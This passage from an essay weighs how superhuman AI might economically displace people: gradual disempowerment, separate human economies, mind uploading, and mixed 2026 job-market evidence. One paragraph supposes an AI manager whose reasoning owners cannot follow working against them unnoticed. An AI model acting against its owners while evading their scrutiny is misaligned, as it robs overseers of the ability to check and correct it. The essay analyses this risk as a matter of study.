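Tom Davidson makes a similar objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, people can tax them, or competition between AIs may push their pay down to the cost of running them. He expects a few people to end up with most of the power, and thinks it about ten times less likely that everyone would lose it if developers had already learned to make AI do what people intend.

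This is a good answer to the claim that people as a whole would lose their wealth, but it offers little reassurance to people who own nothing. Legal ownership can also become a formality. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. But kings lost that power partly through civil war and revolution, so their history is a poor example of losing control without noticing.

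Jedlička doubts that people would accept their decline so quietly. Accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that could slow or reverse the process, such as protest, organised opposition and new laws. People may also act on what they expect, as when a rumour causes a run on a healthy bank, and fear of superintelligence could cause upheaval before anyone builds it.

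Opposition is likely, but people would have more bargaining power before AI replaced them than afterwards. Workers have often won concessions by going on strike, but a strike achieves nothing if the employer doesn't need the strikers.

The size and nature of the gap between humans and AI matter more for owners' control than for their income. If owners only think more slowly than an AI manager, they can ask other AIs to check its accounts and explain them. If the manager's reasoning were beyond human understanding, owners could judge it only by its results, and might notice too late that it was working against them.

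### Could people trade only with each other?

People whose work was no longer wanted in the AI economy could still need each other's work. A farmer could feed a builder in return for roof repairs, however cheaply AI did both jobs elsewhere. They might not even need to agree to avoid AI's products, because people with no outside income can't buy imports, however cheap. Old Order Amish communities in North America live partly this way. They limit modern technology and trade a good deal among themselves, though they also sell to outsiders.

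If AI companies paid wages too low to live on, people with a farm would work on it instead. Their standard of living would depend on what they could make with their own land, tools and knowledge, and AI's superiority would not reduce that.

The difficulty is access to land and energy, which Barnett expects to be the last constraints on an automated economy. Suppose a family can grow food worth $3,000 a year on a field, and an AI company offers $10,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. The family would lose the field to the company if they rent it, and if they own it, they could keep farming but would be better off leasing it to the company and buying food made by AI. Landowners would have a reason to take themselves and their land out of the human economy, leaving people without land nowhere to work. Restrepo's zone without AI has the same weakness.

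The price of pasture in Montana suggests that land is not yet that scarce. Trammell and Patel think natural resources may keep earning a small share of income for a long time, although that share would presumably approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels filled the world. A separate economy could therefore support people for a while, especially if the law reserved land for them. It could survive a gap of any size or kind, since nobody in it would have to compete with AI, but it would probably be much poorer than the economy around it.

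### Joining the faster side

People might also acquire AI's advantages themselves. In the long term, Millidge hopes humanity can delay its replacement until people can merge with AI or upload themselves by running copies of their minds on computers. An upload could think faster as hardware improved and could copy itself exactly.

Speed alone wouldn't guarantee an income. An uploaded accountant who worked a thousand times faster could do a thousand times as many accounts, but would also have to pay for compute. Suppose running the upload takes ten units of compute and an AI can do the same work with one. Competition would push the price of the work down to the cost of one unit, so the upload would earn a tenth of what it cost to run. This is a real danger because brains evolved to run bodies, which an AI accountant doesn't need to do. To support themselves, uploads would have to become about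 as efficient as AI or live on income from compute they owned.

Enhancement could close a gap of degree if added hardware works as Deutsch expects. Closing a gap of kind would mean changing how a person thinks, perhaps so much that old friends would no longer recognise them. Rich people could probably also upgrade first. Another of Millidge's readers expected several levels of superhuman ability, with people at the lower levels unable to restrain those above them.

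Uploading would also make it harder to say who counts as a person in the economy. If one accountant made a million copies of herself, official statistics might include a million new human jobs, but other accountants would face as much competition as if the copies were AIs. Human work might never become worthless if uploads counted as human, yet people who hadn't uploaded could still be out of work. Governments would also have to decide whether each copy could vote and claim a pension. If copies could vote, anyone who could afford enough of them could win an election. If copies had neither right, people who uploaded themselves might give up the political rights that protected their income.

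### What current job figures reveal

It is not yet clear whether AI is reducing demand for human work, and news coverage has been mixed. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, links on its *In the news* page to a September 2026 article in *The Economist* headlined "The jobs apocalypse is postponed" and an October article in *Business Insider* about white-collar business thriving while jobs dry up.

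Economists disagree too. In June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* asked David Autor, Martha Gimbel and Anton Korinek whether an AI jobs apocalypse was coming, according to MIT's *WSJ* (2026) notice. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil traces the wider dispute to disagreement over when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs. Tawil puts Korinek among "the alarmed" and Autor, with a qualification, among "the excited". Gimbel has said elsewhere that the pressing question is how painful the transition will be, according to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*.

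The newspaper also asked a panel of 16 economists for forecasts. Chandar reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that all of them expected AI to raise productivity, but five, including Restrepo, expected it to reduce the number of jobs, eight expected no change and two expected growth. In July, a group of economists including the Nobel laureate Michael Spence issued a statement. Fortune (2026) described them as demanding better information and admitting they can't yet see where AI is leading.

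Better data on today's jobs would help governments manage the next few years, but we would learn little from it about superintelligence. While AI's abilities remain uneven, it can raise the pay of workers who do what it can't and replace those who don't. Job figures also can't distinguish a gap of degree from a gap of kind. If a company stops hiring junior analysts, the figures look the same whether AI does their work more cheaply or does something they could never understand. In the bread and wine economy, pay was at a record high when only people could make wine, so figures from that stage would have given no sign of the coming fall.
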